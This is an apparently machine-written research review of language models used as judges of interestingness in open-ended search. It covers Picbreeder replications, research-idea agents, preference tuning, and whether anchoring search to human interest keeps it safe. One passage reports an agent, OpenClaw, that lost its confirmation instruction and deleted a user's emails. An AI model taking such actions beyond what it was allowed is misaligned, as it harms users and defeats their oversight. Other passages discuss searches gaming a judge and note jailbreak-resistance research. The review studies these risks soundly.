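- Visual coverage is how widely the images differ in appearance. The calculation picks 100 images that are far apart in an embedding and finds how large a sphere around each one must be for the spheres to contain the whole archive.
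- Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to one-sentence captions of the images, which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes.
- Tree balance is how evenly the archive's family tree branches. It is low when most images descend from a few favourites.

Earle and colleagues took the human figures from the historical archive. For a lower bound, they made every choice of parent, starting point and publication at random.

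| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro, default settings | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic recall | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| Visual coverage | 0.681 | 0.614 | 0.612 |
| Semantic coverage | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Tree balance | 0.363 | 0.235 | 0.540 |

The model closed roughly three-quarters of the gap between random choices and people on semantic recall, but only 3% on visual coverage and 11% on semantic coverage. It steered well towards recognisable objects, but its archives were hardly more varied than those produced by random choices. Random choices score low on coverage, probably because nothing refines the images, so many stay vague and look alike.

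The model's tree balance was well below the human figure. It kept returning to the same published images and rarely started from scratch. Tree balance has no best value, since random branching scores highest, but the gap between the model and humans still matters.

The archives often contained dozens of trivial variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. The model's steps were also smaller than people's. Its own route to a car went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then the car. This comparison rests on a single pair of examples that the researchers picked, but it fits the low tree balance.

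The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on semantic recall, and its archives filled with mushroom-like shapes. Earle and colleagues describe it as more of a perfectionist. The smaller Gemini models drifted towards busy, noise-like patterns, and two small Qwen models produced little else. Mixing judges by assigning a random Gemini model to each session did not beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on recall either.

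### Random choices, memory and personas

Earle and colleagues then changed one feature of the search at a time. By default, the model made every choice itself, with memory of only its previous step and no assigned personality.

| Setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
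| All selections random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Memory of the full session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personas | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

Making a quarter of the selections at random increased both kinds of coverage without lowering recall, although the images looked less sharp. When half or more of the selections were random, recall fell too. Tree balance rose only slightly, even when every selection within a session was random, because the model still chose which published image to continue from and clearly favoured some over others. The images looked more varied but were still closely related. If distant ancestors matter for later discoveries, as they did on the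 way from the face to the car, random choices within a session don't fix the more serious problem.

Without memory, the model kept publishing duplicates. A one-step memory helped a great deal, but a two-step memory lowered recall and both kinds of coverage. With a ten-step memory, several runs filled up with nearly photographic images of soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that a longer record of its own choices leads the model to reinforce goals it has set for itself.

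Coverage mostly recovered when the model had memory of the full session, but memory may not be the cause. Only the prompt for that setting also told the model to explain how its image differed from the closest one in the archive and not to publish anything redundant or boring. No run combined these extra instructions with a short memory, so their contribution is unknown.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,000 personality traits for the personas, such as a liking for images that evoke campfire smoke, or the habits of a bored teenager trying to break the system. Each session drew one at random. When the pool held only ten, the personas split the archive into separate areas. One persona, which looked for the dry red of terracotta, published many nearly identical red squares.

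With 1,000 personas, the 100 images on offer were unlikely to include one that suited a given session's persona, so the session probably had to start from one that didn't. Earle and colleagues think this mismatch may have produced the more varied results. Visual coverage rose to about three-quarters of the way from the random level to the human level, and semantic coverage reached the human level.

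Some of that gain is not real variety. Noise-like patterns, usually grey, made up 10% to 20% of these archives and were almost absent in other settings. They contributed heavily to the high semantic coverage, most likely because the captioning model described meaningless patterns in many different ways. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, which cause a model to detect something that isn't there.

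The effect is still larger than the earlier photograph experiment would suggest. In that experiment, demographic personas did not change GPT-4o's choices between everyday photographs. A specific whim may change a model's choices more than a demographic label does, though the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

### Other explanations for the gap with people

The model's instructions may account for much of the gap. Its prompt told it to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", a goal that visitors to Picbreeder did not have. A model following this instruction should score well on semantic recall and seldom pursue unfamiliar shapes, and the default results show this pattern. Rerunning the experiment without that instruction would be a simple check.

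The human archive was also made by many people. Earle and colleagues mention one prolific visitor who kept choosing clean basic shapes and straight lines, while others favoured insects or faces. If that visitor had made all 2,000 images, the archive might have been as repetitive as the model's. Comparing the default model with the whole site therefore overstates the difference between a model and a person, but it is still the relevant comparison for a designer who plans to use a single model as the judge.

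The models' sessions also differed from the visitors'. Half of the visitors' sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, and the longest lasted 765. The models had to complete 20, because when they could stop freely, they published almost immediately and quit. They also began every session with no memory of earlier ones, which visitors could have.

All the measures except tree balance rely on other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro even wrote the captions for archives it had bred itself. No people rated the finished archives, although Earle and colleagues suggest that as a next step. They tested the interventions on only one model, partly because of cost. They had spent about $150,000 on calls to Gemini, and a full-memory run as large as the human archive costs around $10,000.

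Finally, the experiment can't show whether preference tuning caused the favouritism. Earle and colleagues suggest that training models to be as helpful as possible on problems with checkable answers may make them less inclined to choose on a whim, but they did not test a model without such training.

### Searches for research ideas

Studies of automated research provide more evidence, but usually with less control over the generator. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas from five systems, each combined with five language models. Each idea started from five related papers, and the ideas covered 155 research areas, from offshore wind power to pancreatic cancer. They defined breadth as the average embedding distance between two ideas in the same area. The models' ideas had a breadth of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers.

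How the systems judged their ideas made only a modest difference. Co-Scientist, which ranks hypotheses in a tournament and rewards novelty, had a breadth of 0.563. ResearchAgent, in which separate model calls score each stage of a proposal, had a breadth of 0.570. A single request to a model, without judging, scored 0.546. In this comparison, model judges did not narrow the range of ideas and may have widened it slightly. But the systems also differ in other ways, including whether they can search the literature.

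The choice of model mattered about as much. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five, had the narrowest ideas, at 0.518, but it was the only model whose ideas fell in areas where human papers get as many citations as the follow-up work by people. As with Gemini 3 Pro in the Picbreeder experiment, a more capable model did not explore more widely.

Some of the overall gap may come from how the ideas were generated. An idea based on five papers will tend to fall between them, so a collection of such ideas will be more tightly packed than the papers, even if the model has no bias. A stronger finding is that the agents mostly looked for new ways to answer existing questions. 90.4% of the ideas introduced a new method, but only 10.5% posed a research question that was absent from the starting papers.

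Using more models adds little variety. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked models for hypotheses that would extend published papers in materials science. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones, compared with 3.6 for ten from ten different models.

Starting from varied human ideas did not have a lasting effect either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), teams of five AI agents looked for ways to make a small model resist jailbreaks, prompts that get around its safety training. Some teams received one human idea to share, and others received five different ones. The researchers sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured their variety in bits. The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally common families, and those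 with one idea started at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

The agents could measure how well each method worked, so they may have converged on one family because it was the best. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents look for signals that predict financial returns, gives a reason to doubt that early convergence is efficient. Across 28 runs, those with more similar ideas within a round tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.43). But two GPT models had both the most varied ideas and the largest sets of useful signals, so general ability may explain part of the correlation.

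Agents have to rely on judgment when there is no score. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studied this in Station, a simulated research community in which six agents built on Gemini, Claude and GPT models choose their own projects. The agents received the main question of a recent machine-learning paper without its findings and had no web access. Across three papers, they rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, while two other research systems each rediscovered less than 21%.

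Station has two features that directly affect the agents' judgment. A supervisor agent makes the others commit to a project for a minimum period, and the agents must regularly assess their work, often from the viewpoint of a human researcher in the field. When the agents tried to rediscover the findings of a paper about how game-playing agents plan ahead, removing both features lowered the rediscovery score from 75.8% to 57.9%. This is one of the few experiments that change how a model judges its own direction and measure the effect on discovery. But Du and Chung removed the features together, so the drop may come only from the agents persisting less. The score also measures agreement with what human researchers chose to report, so a valuable finding they missed would not count.

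To see whether the agents had good ideas beyond that paper, Du and Chung asked one of its authors to rate the 24 proposals that did not overlap with its findings. The author scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and commented that they dwelt on minor details. This is weak evidence, because the only rater had a stake in the topic and leaving out the overlapping proposals removed those the author would probably have liked best. But the agents' behaviour on another paper, about memory in neural networks, is consistent with the low ratings. They often worked on improving performance, which they could measure, instead of explaining how the networks remember and forget. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good.

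A search also doesn't have to follow the model's first preference every time. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) has a model list several hypotheses with probabilities, as in Verbalized Sampling, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The system tried an average of 4.11 kinds of strategy per run, compared with 2.20 and 2.43 for two rival systems. The rivals differ in other ways too, and the count relies on rough keyword labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the random pick.

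### Code search with and without a judge

In evolutionary code search, a language model repeatedly alters programs and the search keeps the better ones. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection to see what the model does alone. They gave a model a short program for steering an agent around a grid, asked for an altered version, accepted any valid program it returned, and repeated this 300 times. They counted distinct programs and distinct structures. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

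In 87% of 150 such chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures. Conventional mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143. Many chains ended up alternating between the same two programs. A search that uses a model to write its candidates can therefore be narrow before a judge rejects any of them.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140 structures on average, while asking for a small mutation led to 1.7. Part of the narrowness therefore came from following instructions, since many of the prompts asked for minor changes. But a long series of small changes could still have led far from the starting program, and most chains kept returning to earlier programs instead.

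The seven models Gurkan and colleagues tested also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. The two models tested both with and without reasoning were more varied with it. These comparisons used only one chain for each model and prompt. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) varied how many solutions a code search keeps and how often it chooses at random. It also found large differences between models before it changed anything about the search. A remedy that works with one model may therefore do little for another.

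### Whether tuning shrinks a search

In theory, a preference-tuned model will produce fewer alternatives for a search. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this prediction. It compares models before training, after standard training on a single reward, and after training meant to preserve variety.

Their method uses the fact that a reward often has several parts, such as the separate tests a program must pass. The model writes a set of answers S in one go, usually three. Each answer y has a list of rewards r(y), and training draws random weights w for the parts and scores the set by its best answer under those weights:

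R(S) = average over w of the highest w·r(y) in S.

Suppose there are two parts. Answer A scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and answer B does the reverse. Two copies of A score 0.5 on average, because the first part has an average weight of 0.5. A and B together score 0.75 on average, because one of them satisfies whichever part has the larger weight. The model therefore scores higher by giving answers that are good in different ways.

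In one task, Qwen3-4B had to find routes through mazes while collecting items and avoiding lava. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues took the best of several attempts and scored it on the single reward that standard training had used.

| Model | Best of 3 attempts | Best of 10 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.341 | 0.596 | 0.714 |
| After standard training | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
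| After training for variety | 0.512 | 0.591 | 0.593 |

After standard training, extra attempts did not help because the model kept producing equivalent routes. The original model did worse than the trained one with three attempts but far better with 30. Training reduced what a search could find here, and even training for variety did not fully prevent this.

The other three tasks gave a different result, since varied answers don't help much if few of them are competent. On questions that require combining several passages, the original model scored 0.423 with 30 attempts, compared with 0.728 after standard training and 0.832 after training for variety.

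Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve, an evolutionary code search, with two models, one given standard training and one trained for variety. They chose 32 programming problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. Over 200 rounds, the search using the model with standard training stopped making progress early, while the search using the model trained for variety kept finding new solutions. The type of training can therefore determine how far an evolutionary search gets. Both models started from the same instruction-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't compare tuning with no tuning.

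These rewards mostly came from tests with correct answers, not from human preferences. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used the UltraFeedback preference data with a reward model that scores five qualities, the five scores nearly always agreed, so the best answer found by training for variety was no better than the best from standard methods. If raters' standards for what is interesting also overlap this much, splitting the reward into parts may not protect unusual ideas.

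Training can also widen a search. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), further training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose research raised its coverage of research approaches from 0.738 to 0.943. Removing the random swaps of actions from the training lowered coverage by 0.099, which is consistent with the benefit of random choices in the Picbreeder experiment. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) trains the generator during an evolutionary search, using a tuning objective modified to preserve variety. With three different models, this method outperformed FunSearch, an earlier method that leaves the generator unchanged.

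Outside a search, the comparison between base and tuned models is clearer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured a base model and several versions trained from it. The base model's creative writing contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct kinds of story, compared with about 2.6 for two fully tuned versions. Those two versions also beat the base model in more than 97% of quality comparisons. A version trained only with reinforcement learning, without a reward for creative writing, kept nearly all the variety but won just half of its comparisons.

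These tests of training all change the generator, and none compares a base model with its tuned version as judges in the same search. The Picbreeder replication would suit that comparison, because random mutation supplies the images whichever model is choosing.

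## Does anchoring to human interest keep open-ended search aligned?

The experiments with models as judges measured how varied, useful or recognisable a search's results were, but not whether they were safe. Safety is one of the main reasons researchers give for anchoring search to human interest. They hope that a search anchored this way will also stay aligned, meaning that it keeps producing things people would endorse on reflection and does not cause them serious harm.

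### The argument for anchoring

The argument has four steps, which different papers support:

1. An open-ended search has too many possible directions to explore without guidance. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, a system may disappear into obscure theorems or useless proteins.
2. Human interest steers the search towards results people value. Zhang and colleagues, who developed OMNI, describe it as a sense of potential that works even when nobody knows where an idea will lead.
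3. People can learn from results chosen in this way. On Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system whose output people cannot learn from is not open-ended for them at all.
4. People can oversee what they understand. Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can give informed direction to a search without at least partly grasping the significance of what it produces.

Hughes and colleagues call human observers "pre-eminent" for safety because people and machines may differ in memory. Someone who reads progressively harder Wikipedia articles keeps learning until they forget the earlier ones. An article on the chain rule, for example, stops making sense once the reader has forgotten what a derivative is. A superhuman system with a larger memory could keep finding its own discoveries novel and learnable long after people had stopped understanding them. If the system were its own observer, it would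 still count as open-ended, and the definition would not show that people could no longer follow its discoveries.

None of these researchers claims that anchoring is enough. According to Hughes and colleagues, directing an open-ended system towards any objective while keeping it open-ended is an open problem. OMNI's safety appendix suggests that feedback from people or other models could update the judge and make it less likely to select dangerous tasks, but says further research is needed to find out how well this works.

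Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, see a basic tension between control and creativity. They compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell one another. The second society will probably make little progress, while the first may also discover better biological or nuclear weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues do not know how to design a system that gets most of the benefit with little of the risk.

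They also distinguish three levels at which a search can go wrong. The designer has an ideal objective, such as beneficial discoveries, but the search responds only to explicit incentives, the pressures that decide what survives. If the search produces agents that learn, those agents acquire incentives of their own. For example, evolution's explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, but it produced people who want sex and use birth control.

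An interestingness judge is an explicit incentive, so even a perfect one would control only which tasks an agent practises. An agent trained on many interesting tasks could still learn to pursue something that happened to accompany success.

### Interest, value and understanding

The step from interest to value is the weakest, because people find dangerous discoveries interesting too. In the free society that Ecoffet and colleagues describe, scientists follow their own curiosity rather than a model of human interest, and the society still ends up with weapons.

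A judge of interest can raise the share of dangerous results. In an invented example, a search generates a million molecules, of which 100 are dangerous. The judge keeps 10,000 of them, including 50 of the dangerous ones, because it rates extreme potency as interesting. The number of dangerous molecules has halved, but their share has risen from one in 10,000 to one in 200. If a laboratory can make only 1,000 molecules and picks them at random, it will make 0.1 dangerous ones on average without the judge and five with it. The effect would reverse if people found dangerous molecules dull. Whether anchoring helps therefore depends on how interest and danger are related in a particular field, and nobody seems to have measured this for any of the searches described so far.

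It also matters whose interest the judge models. A model of average taste may match the taste of few actual people, and the strongest models' ratings of mathematics problems varied much less than people's did. Specialists are often the people best placed to notice a danger. A toxicologist may find a small change to a molecule alarming when most readers would overlook it, and a judge that models the typical reader won't flag it for the toxicologist. Hughes and colleagues want a system that actively shows its users unexpected and possibly important results, which is harder than predicting what most people would like.

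Learning from a system also doesn't ensure that people can oversee it. Formally, learnability requires only that an observer's predictions improve with experience. A player can get better at predicting a Go program's moves without finding out where it will fail, and even superhuman Go programs have had serious faults that amateurs learned to exploit.

Oversight also requires the power to intervene. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident with OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent told to ask its user for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the agent lost that instruction and began deleting the user's emails. The task was ordinary and the user fully understood it, but could not stop the agent remotely.

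If people must understand each result before the search builds on it, the search can go no faster than they can learn. Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. They cite OpenClaw, which grew to more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its public collection of add-on skills. This shows that security can lag behind rapid growth, but not that the trade-off is unavoidable. Better tools for explaining results might let people keep up with a faster search.

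### Why approval may not last

Suppose people have examined a search's output so far and found nothing wrong. Sheth and colleagues argue that this approval need not hold for later, stranger output. In their formal version, an observer who has seen everything up to time t can estimate the harm that any future artifact A would do. Call this estimate R_t(A), and let ε be the highest acceptable risk. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* such that

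R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε but R_t(A_t*) > ε.

In words, the observer would accept one future artifact as safe, but a later one would exceed the same limit on harm. A parallel condition uses an artifact's distance from human values instead of harm. It fails in the same way when one artifact is acceptably close to those values and a later one is not.

Both conditions describe a possible failure but do not prove that one will occur. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that the condition about values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. A program that composed ever more inventive melodies might remain novel and learnable forever without harming anyone. Novelty does imply that the inspections made up to any given time become less and less informative about what comes later.

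The conditions use the observer's own estimate for both artifacts, so a judge that assessed each artifact as it appeared, with the same limit, would reject the later one. They also leave out the more worrying case, in which the later artifact is harmful but the estimate stays low because the observer has never met anything like it. Fresh checks offer much less protection in that case. Similarly, models whose judgments of interest tracked people's ratings of contest problems did much worse on problems that models had written.

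Sheth and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which human preferences adapt to what the machine produces. If people see thousands of results that a narrow judge has selected, they may come to find that kind of result interesting. Agreement between the judge and its users would then rise without the judge getting any better. Comparing against ratings from people who had not seen the search's output could detect this.

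### Optimising against the judge

A fixed judge becomes less reliable the harder a search optimizes for its judgments. Zhang and colleagues warn of this, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They expect such optimization to expose serious faults in any model of interest.

The more candidates a search considers, the more likely it is to select a worthless one that the judge overrates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is worthless but mistakenly gets the top score. A search that keeps the best of ten candidates will keep one of these about 1% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one is in the pool rises to 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain, even though the judge is equally accurate in all three cases. Training the generator on the judge's scores increases the risk further, because the generator learns to produce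 such candidates more often.

An additional experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how a flaw in a measure of interestingness can stay hidden until a new kind of task appears. They replaced the language model's verdicts with a cruder measure, grouping tasks by the similarity of their descriptions and treating a task as boring if its group already contained one marked interesting. When the only boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting more wood, agents trained with this measure did as well as those trained with the language model. When the researchers added compound tasks, such as collecting wood and then stone, the agents did significantly worse, probably because a long compound description looks very different from a short one even when the agent can already do both parts. Adding these tasks was enough to expose the flaw, although nobody had trained a generator to exploit it.

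Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called *Open-Endedness with Human Feedback*, which starts with a language model that already captures some of what interests people, then trains it further on people's evaluations of its judgments, as often as necessary. Two similar methods from 2023, *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* and *Diversity from Human Feedback*, use people's judgments to learn which differences between solutions matter, then search for solutions that differ in those ways. *Diversity from Human Feedback* reports results that were more diverse by human standards than those of a method that learned the differences from the data alone. Human feedback can therefore correct how a search measures variety, but these gains are in diversity rather than safety.

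How well such feedback works depends on which candidates people see. In the example above, 10,000 candidates would contain about ten fakes. If people rated 100 candidates at random, they would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a fake. If they rated the 100 with the highest scores, they would probably see all ten. Ratings are therefore most useful for finding fakes when people rate the candidates the judge scores highest. To find good candidates that the judge wrongly rejected, people would need to rate some with low scores.

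New ratings also have limits that no sampling plan can remove. If training pools them into a single reward, it can again favour the majority's taste. If people rate only how interesting tasks are, the judge will learn to predict their interest more accurately, including their interest in dangerous chemistry. The hope expressed in the safety appendix that feedback will reduce the selection of dangerous tasks makes sense only if raters also identify which tasks are dangerous. That amounts to training a safety judge, whose ratings may conflict with the interest judge's.

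### The case for leaving human taste behind

Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (which trains systems by trial, error and reward), argue that human judgment limits discovery. In an essay quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they say that rewarding a system for what an expert approves of in advance creates an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system can't discover better strategies that the expert underrates. They want rewards to come from measured effects in the environment instead.

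*The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, objects that the proposal in *The Era of Experience* does not solve alignment. Measured effects are hard to dispute, but someone still has to decide which effects to reward. A search rewarded for how strongly a molecule acts on nerve cells could find poisons as readily as medicines.

Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) is the usual source for the claim that nobody can foresee which stepping stones will lead to an important result. Stanley and Lehman mainly criticize fixed objectives. They think people often sense that something is worth exploring without knowing what it will lead to, and that a search can use that sense in place of a goal. They also helped to write OMNI, which cites their book in support of human interest. The unpredictability of stepping stones is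 an argument against judging candidates by their distance from a known goal. It counts against human interest only if people's sense of what is worth exploring often fails.

Anchoring to human interest has failed at least some of the time. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) gives an example from AI research. For decades, early successes with programs that manipulate symbols according to rules drew interest and funding away from neural networks, the approach behind today's language models. Computers were also too weak to train large networks, so researchers' taste only partly explains the neglect. An AI judge trained on the field's papers from those decades would probably have called neural networks a dead end.

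A search can also work without a model of human interest. Hughes and colleagues describe POET, a program that creates obstacle courses and trains a population of simulated agents on them. It favours courses that some agents handle better than others, and it occasionally moves agents between courses. Training on easier courses first lets some agents eventually master courses that they could not learn through direct training. But POET's designers chose the kinds of terrain it could build, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing novelty once the agents can cross all of them.

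The most detailed evidence for avoiding human attention comes from materials science and medicine. In *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, Sourati and Evans (2021) questioned whether imitating human ability was the best use of AI when tens of millions of scientists and engineers were already at work. Their *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a program that can be set to follow scientists' attention or avoid it.

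The program builds a network from published papers, linking materials, their properties and the researchers who studied them. If a long chain of researchers separates a material from a property, scientists are unlikely to think of connecting the two. The program combines this distance with an estimate of scientific plausibility, which it learns from the text of the papers. A setting called β controls how much each counts. At −1 the program suggests the ideas closest to current researchers, at 0 it uses only plausibility, and at 1 it suggests the most remote ideas, regardless of plausibility.

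Sourati and Evans scored the suggestions with theoretical calculations, such as how well a material should turn heat into electricity or how close a drug's targets are to a disease's proteins. They could do this for about 45% of the properties they studied. As β rose above 0, scientists became much less likely to publish the suggested ideas, but the average scores held up until about 0.4. In the cases they examined, the scores rose above those of published discoveries before falling. Values of β between 0.2 and 0.3 were the most consistently promising.

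This is good evidence that scientists crowd together and leave promising ideas nearby unexplored, but weaker evidence for abandoning human anchoring. At the best settings, plausibility still counts for more than remoteness, and the program learns plausibility from what people have written. The theoretical scores also measure promise rather than benefit, since a compound that interacts strongly with a disease's proteins might help patients or poison them.

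Duede and Evans call an AI system a "cultural alien" if its ideas are unfamiliar but scientists can understand them, and they place Sourati and Evans's program in this group. A "cognitive alien" would make predictions that no human could represent, such as a pattern of associations in 1,000 dimensions. The distinction matters for oversight because the argument for anchoring gives a strong reason to avoid cognitive aliens but little reason to avoid cultural aliens, since people can learn from results they would never have thought interesting beforehand. A judge that predicts people's first reactions would reject ideas from both kinds of system.

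### What AlphaGo shows

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is the best-known example of a system that went beyond expert taste and remained learnable. It made moves that professionals would rarely have considered and beat the strongest of them. According to Hughes and colleagues, people who study its play can win more often against it, but further training produces new strategies that beat them again.

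In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, the quality of the players' decisions stayed much the same for 66 years. It began to rise after AlphaGo's matches in 2016 and 2017, and players also started introducing new moves earlier in the game. Before those matches, new moves contributed less on average to good decisions than familiar ones, so the experts' caution about novelty was reasonable given what they could find on their own.

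The study compares periods, so other changes in professional Go could account for some of the improvement. Shin and colleagues also used a superhuman program to assess the moves, so a player could score better by memorising openings that such programs rate highly, without necessarily understanding them. Still, the results fit the claim that people can learn from ideas their own taste had excluded.

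Hughes and colleagues reply that people found AlphaGo's play novel and learnable largely because people invented the game. Humans chose the board, the legal moves and the definition of winning. AlphaGo didn't need a judge to predict which moves experts would like, because every strategy it found was a way to pursue a goal people had already set. It also could do nothing in the world except place stones.

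This reply moves the anchor from the judge to the environment. It suggests that designers can stop using human taste to choose candidates when human-made rules limit what a candidate can be and do. Formal mathematics is fairly similar, since a proof checker accepts only valid steps, although the rules do not make a proof easy to follow. Chemistry is very different. People did not invent its laws and may not understand what a search finds, and a molecule can do harm outside the program that proposed it.

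### Target, filter and safety check

A judge of interest can serve as a target or as a filter, and a safety check is a separate device from both:

- As a target, interest is the quantity that the search tries to make as high as possible.
- As a filter, interest removes dull candidates, and some other rule chooses among the rest.
- A safety check rejects candidates that are likely to do harm, however interesting they are.

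OMNI uses interest mainly as a filter, since learning progress determines how often each remaining task comes up. The model's judgment of what is interesting had more influence in the kitchen experiment, where the model also proposed the tasks. Neither version had a safety check, though a simulated kitchen has little need for one.

An invented search over molecules shows how much the results can differ. A judge scores five candidates for interest and a separate program estimates their hazard, both from 0 to 100. The search keeps the two highest-scoring candidates if interest is the target, or every candidate scoring 50 or more if interest is a filter. The safety check keeps every candidate with a hazard below 10.

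| Candidate | Interest | Hazard | Target keeps it | Filter keeps it | Safety check keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight variant of a known painkiller | 15 | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Antibiotic that works in a new way | 80 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nerve poison of record strength | 92 | 95 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Molecule with amazing predicted properties that nobody could make | 97 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
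| Odd ring-shaped molecule that could later lead to a new class of drugs | 35 | 3 | No | No | Yes |

The target does worst because it keeps the poison and the impossible molecule but misses the antibiotic. A generator trained on that selection would produce more poisons and impossible molecules. The filter keeps the antibiotic but also the poison. The safety check removes only the poison, so the dull painkiller and the impossible molecule stay in the search.

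Together, the filter and the safety check leave the antibiotic and the impossible molecule, and a chemist could then rule out the impossible one. But the search still loses the ring-shaped molecule, the only stepping stone in the list. It could keep that molecule by sometimes choosing at random among all candidates that pass the safety check, including those the judge rates as dull. Random choice would be reckless in chemistry without the safety check, so a good check lets the search rely less on human taste.

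If the check runs only at the end of the search, the poison may already have entered the archive and shaped hundreds of later candidates. Ecoffet and colleagues go further and ask how a search can find desirable results without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. For molecules, this would mean estimating a compound's hazard before anyone makes it, and perhaps before the search works out how to make it.

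One robot experiment shows that a search for novelty can stay within a separate limit. *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022) describes a robot that tries many ways of moving while staying inside a circular safe area. With earlier methods, which chose behaviours at random, the robot wandered deep into the dangerous region. The new method favoured the most novel behaviours but accounted for the risk of leaving the area, and it used a recovery routine if the robot stepped outside. The robot rarely stepped beyond the edge and never went more than 50 centimetres past it, the distance at which the researchers would have had to put it back.

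That safe area was a circle the researchers had drawn in advance. Nobody can draw such a boundary around all harmful molecules or research ideas. A program trained on known poisons may give a low hazard score to a poison that works in an unfamiliar way, and a search for novelty favours unfamiliar molecules. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search close to behaviours already known to be safe and limiting how much each artifact may differ from the last. Both measures would make hazards easier to foresee, but the search would miss some discoveries.

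Animal breeding offers a loose analogy for selecting on safety itself. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations by choosing the tamest animals. An attempt to increase honey production, however, led to aggressive "killer bees." Selecting for interest is closer to the bee example because it targets a useful property rather than safety.

### The missing experiment

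A direct test would run the same open-ended search with a human-derived judge of interest, with a measure not based on human taste, and with random choices, then count the harmful results from each. There is no known experiment of this kind. Current studies of human-derived judges mostly measure how well they agree with people, as Gangloff does for theorems, or how varied and useful the search results are.

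Ecoffet and colleagues proposed related tests in 2020. They cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which human input made a search for novelty more efficient, and suggest that similar studies could test whether it also makes the products safer. They also ask whether models of human preferences could provide this input instead, because people can't supervise a large search by hand.

Two proposed benchmarks would suit such a study. In one, a search must find good solutions in a list of desirable categories without finding any in a list of forbidden ones. In the other, it must discover as many new ways for a simulated robot to move as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Because the crashes are simulated, they would put nobody at risk. Neither proposal compares different judges of interest, but researchers could easily add that comparison.

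The closest existing result concerns a different kind of judge, a model that *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) trained on a user's labels for imagined behaviour, including unsafe behaviour the agent had never tried. In a simple navigation task, the model identified every unsafe state in the test data, although the agent had not visited any during training. Agents trained with the comparison methods often got caught in a trap, because those methods could ask the user only about states the agent had visited, and it seldom visited unsafe ones.

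This shows that human judgment can make an agent safer. But the agent had a fixed goal, and the user labelled which states were unsafe. If the user had instead labelled the same states as interesting or boring, the agent might have learned to seek out the trap.

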